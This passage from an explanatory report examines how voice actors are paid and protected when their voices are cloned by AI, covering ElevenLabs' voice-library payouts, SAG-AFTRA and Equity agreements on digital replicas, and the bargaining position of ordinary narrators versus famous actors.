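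In 2025, ElevenLabs gave the default rate as about $0.03 per 1,000 characters, but the current version of its *Turn your voice into passive income* gives no rate. At the 2025 rate, the voice's owner would earn $16.20 each time a paying customer generated the whole 90,000-word book. It would take about 150 such books to match one narrator's fee of $2,420. The supporting voices in the *Odyssey* also came from this library. If ElevenLabs paid their owners at that rate, generating all 13 hours once would have cost it about $22, shared among the whole cast.

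The comparison is a little unfair, because the narrator works about 60 hours on each book and a contributor records only once, for which ElevenLabs' *What are Voice Actor Payouts?* recommends about two hours of audio. A clone can also read hundreds of books at once. But contributors need a paid subscription to receive payouts, and the cheapest costs $6 a month. At the old rate, customers would have to generate about 200,000 characters a month, over a third of the example book, before the contributor made a profit.

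Contributors earn less when their voices are used for customer-service agents, ElevenLabs' fastest-growing product. The contract caps their share at $0.01 per minute of conversation, while ElevenLabs' published price for its voice-agent service starts at $0.08 a minute.

Withdrawing a voice can take up to two years, depending on the notice period the contributor chose. A longer period may bring a higher rate, and contributors can lengthen it later but not shorten it. During the notice period, customers who had already added the voice can keep generating new speech with it, and they can keep anything they make. Contributors can switch on a filter against prohibited kinds of text, though ElevenLabs doesn't promise that it will catch everything. Caine, by contrast, can reject any marketplace project before anyone generates speech for it.

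### What the American union has negotiated

SAG-AFTRA accepts that some members will license their voices, and it tries to control the conditions. In March 2023 it said that companies must bargain with the union before seeking digital-replica rights in individual performers' contracts. Disagreement over AI was one reason its film and television members went on strike that July.

SAG-AFTRA's 2024 deal with Narrativ, an online marketplace for AI audio ads, lets actors set their own price at or above the union minimum and requires brands to get their consent for every ad, according to The Star's *Hollywood union strikes deal for advertisers to replicate actors' voices with AI* (2024). In SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, acknowledged that not every member would want to license a replica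 but called the deal "a safe option" for those who did. The union's agreement with Ethovox gives actors session fees and a share of revenue for as long as the company's voice model exists, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox*.

The Narrativ deal gives ordinary actors much the same control over advertising that Caine has in the marketplace. But neither deal requires anyone to hire those actors, and a brand that dislikes the terms can use a cheaper voice elsewhere.

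Union members who work in advertising have had wider protection since 2025, when 96.9% of those voting approved three-year contracts with major advertisers. SAG-AFTRA said the contracts contained its strongest AI terms so far, covering consent, pay and control. The Joint Policy Committee's *2025-2028 AI Dynamic Audio Waiver Year Two* (2026) sets fees for audio advertisements made with a performer's replica. Unlimited digital use costs $521.92 for four weeks, $626.31 for eight weeks and $1,670.15 for a year. The advertiser owes a separate fee even if it built the replica from recordings that no union contract covered. Customising an advertisement, for example with different wording for different listeners, adds half a session fee per commercial. If the raincoat maker ran its eight-week campaign online in the United States with a union actor's replica, it would owe $626.31 on top of the fees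 for making the advertisement.

Under these contracts, an advertiser who uses a replica saves studio time but still has to pay the actor, so there is much less reason to clone someone just to avoid paying them.

The union has gone further on audiobooks. SAG-AFTRA's *Attention All Members Who Do Audiobook Narration Work* forbids members to license a voice replica or help train an AI system for audiobooks unless the company has signed a union agreement. Members who disobey risk discipline. The order stops companies from recruiting union narrators one at a time on poor terms, but it doesn't cover non-union narrators.

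Video-game actors struck over AI in July 2024. GamesIndustry.biz reported that the union won its first AI protections from a game developer, Lightspeed LA, that September, while the strike continued against the big studios. The agreement that members approved in July 2025 requires studios to get a performer's consent for a replica and disclose how they will use it. Performers can also suspend that consent for new material during a strike, so they can stop a studio from using their replicas to record new dialogue.

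The four-year 2026 contract for film and television puts new limits on AI performers, but in return the union can't strike over AI until 2030. The technology is changing quickly, and ElevenLabs released two generations of its main speech model in the roughly 16 months before September 2026. The union may therefore have to wait years before it can strike over a use of clones that nobody foresaw. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reports that 91.4% of voters approved the contract, but only 19.3% of eligible members voted.

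### Equity's position in Britain

The British actors' union, Equity, has been seeking similar terms from Pact, which represents film and television producers. The two have made significant progress on digital replicas and on performers generated entirely by AI, according to The Canary, but not on training data. Equity wants producers to get informed consent before they use recorded performances or digital scans to train AI, and it says Pact hasn't offered adequate guarantees.

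In December 2025 Equity balloted screen performers on whether they would refuse digital scanning to win these protections. They voted overwhelmingly in favour of refusing, though the ballot only tested opinion and didn't authorise industrial action. An experienced actor quoted by The Canary (2025) said young performers find it hard to question being scanned on set and need minimum terms in everyone's contract.

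In the University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earnings, finds UofG survey*, 19% of British performers surveyed said someone had asked them for images or audio to make a digital copy, and 8% said someone had copied them without consent. An older Equity report, *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2023), quotes one actor who took a recording job without realising it was for speech synthesis. Another agreed to become a synthetic voice for a client whose name the recruiters kept secret.

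### Why Caine can refuse and a narrator often can't

Caine loses little by turning down a licensing deal. No other actor can supply his voice, so a company that wants it has to accept his terms or do without. An ordinary narrator competes with other narrators and, by ElevenLabs' count, with more than 17,000 AI voices.

Suppose a client who normally hires an actor five times a year offers her $1,000 to narrate a training video, under a contract that lets the client clone her voice. If she signs, she earns $1,000 today and may lose the other four jobs to her clone. If she refuses, the client hires someone else who will sign, and she probably loses all five. Signing is the better choice for her and for every other actor who gets the offer, even though it makes the profession poorer.

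A good lawyer wouldn't strengthen a voice actor's position much, because the client can still replace her. A union can strengthen it by getting all the actors to refuse the same clause, so that the client has nobody else to hire. California's law on vague replica clauses would also help her in some cases, but a client can get round it by describing the intended uses clearly.

AI voice work can pay enough to tempt actors. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes a casting-board advertisement for an unnamed technology company's AI project, which promised up to $80,000 for 19 hours' work. A national campaign for a big brand might pay $6,000. For an actor with irregular income, $80,000 could be worth more than several years of the jobs the project puts at risk. If the contract states plainly what the company will do with the recordings,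 it would be hard to call the deal exploitation.

### Performers who license and performers who object

Actors who license their voices often have practical reasons. Bogart, the first professional actor to join the Voice Library under her own name, wanted to deal with customers without agents and with "no middlemen, no gatekeeping". Some customers later hired her for live recordings, which is the best evidence in ElevenLabs' post that a clone can create acting work. Fortune (2024) described Magee, an actor from Northern Ireland who had previously worked as a delivery driver and a brewery manager. He hadn't expected AI voices to be his way into the industry but was grateful for the experience.

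Other performers object to the whole idea. The actor quoted on scanning said AI should do laundry, dishes and administration so that people are free to perform. The same Fortune article reported a fear that AI voices might replace all but the most famous actors. Licences like Caine's make that prospect slightly worse, because they let famous actors take on more jobs without spending more time.

Many voice actors have mixed views. In NAVA's 2025 survey, 60% said they would be open to a synthetic version of their voice if someone made it ethically. Comments in the 2026 survey asked for good pay and better safeguards, and one summary reads "I don't trust the AI Industry, but it is seemingly here to stay". NAVA's president, Tim Friedlander, expects serious disruption but not the end of human performance (Fox, 2026, *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting*).

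Morgan Freeman objects to AI voice copies made without permission. In November 2026 he complained that AI can make artists "say things they never said, which has happened to me". Lake (2026), in *Morgan Freeman says AI should do ‘what we actually are dreaming of’*, reports that he has no objection to the technology itself, which he and his producing partner, Lori McCreary, have followed closely for decades. McCreary said that being able to reproduce his voice and performance was "not the same as having the right to do it".

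That position is compatible with Caine's licence, and Freeman didn't say whether he would grant one himself. He can also afford to enforce it. A year earlier he said his lawyers were "very, very busy" with unauthorised copies of his voice, and McCreary says they now get calls every day about people using it to sell things online.
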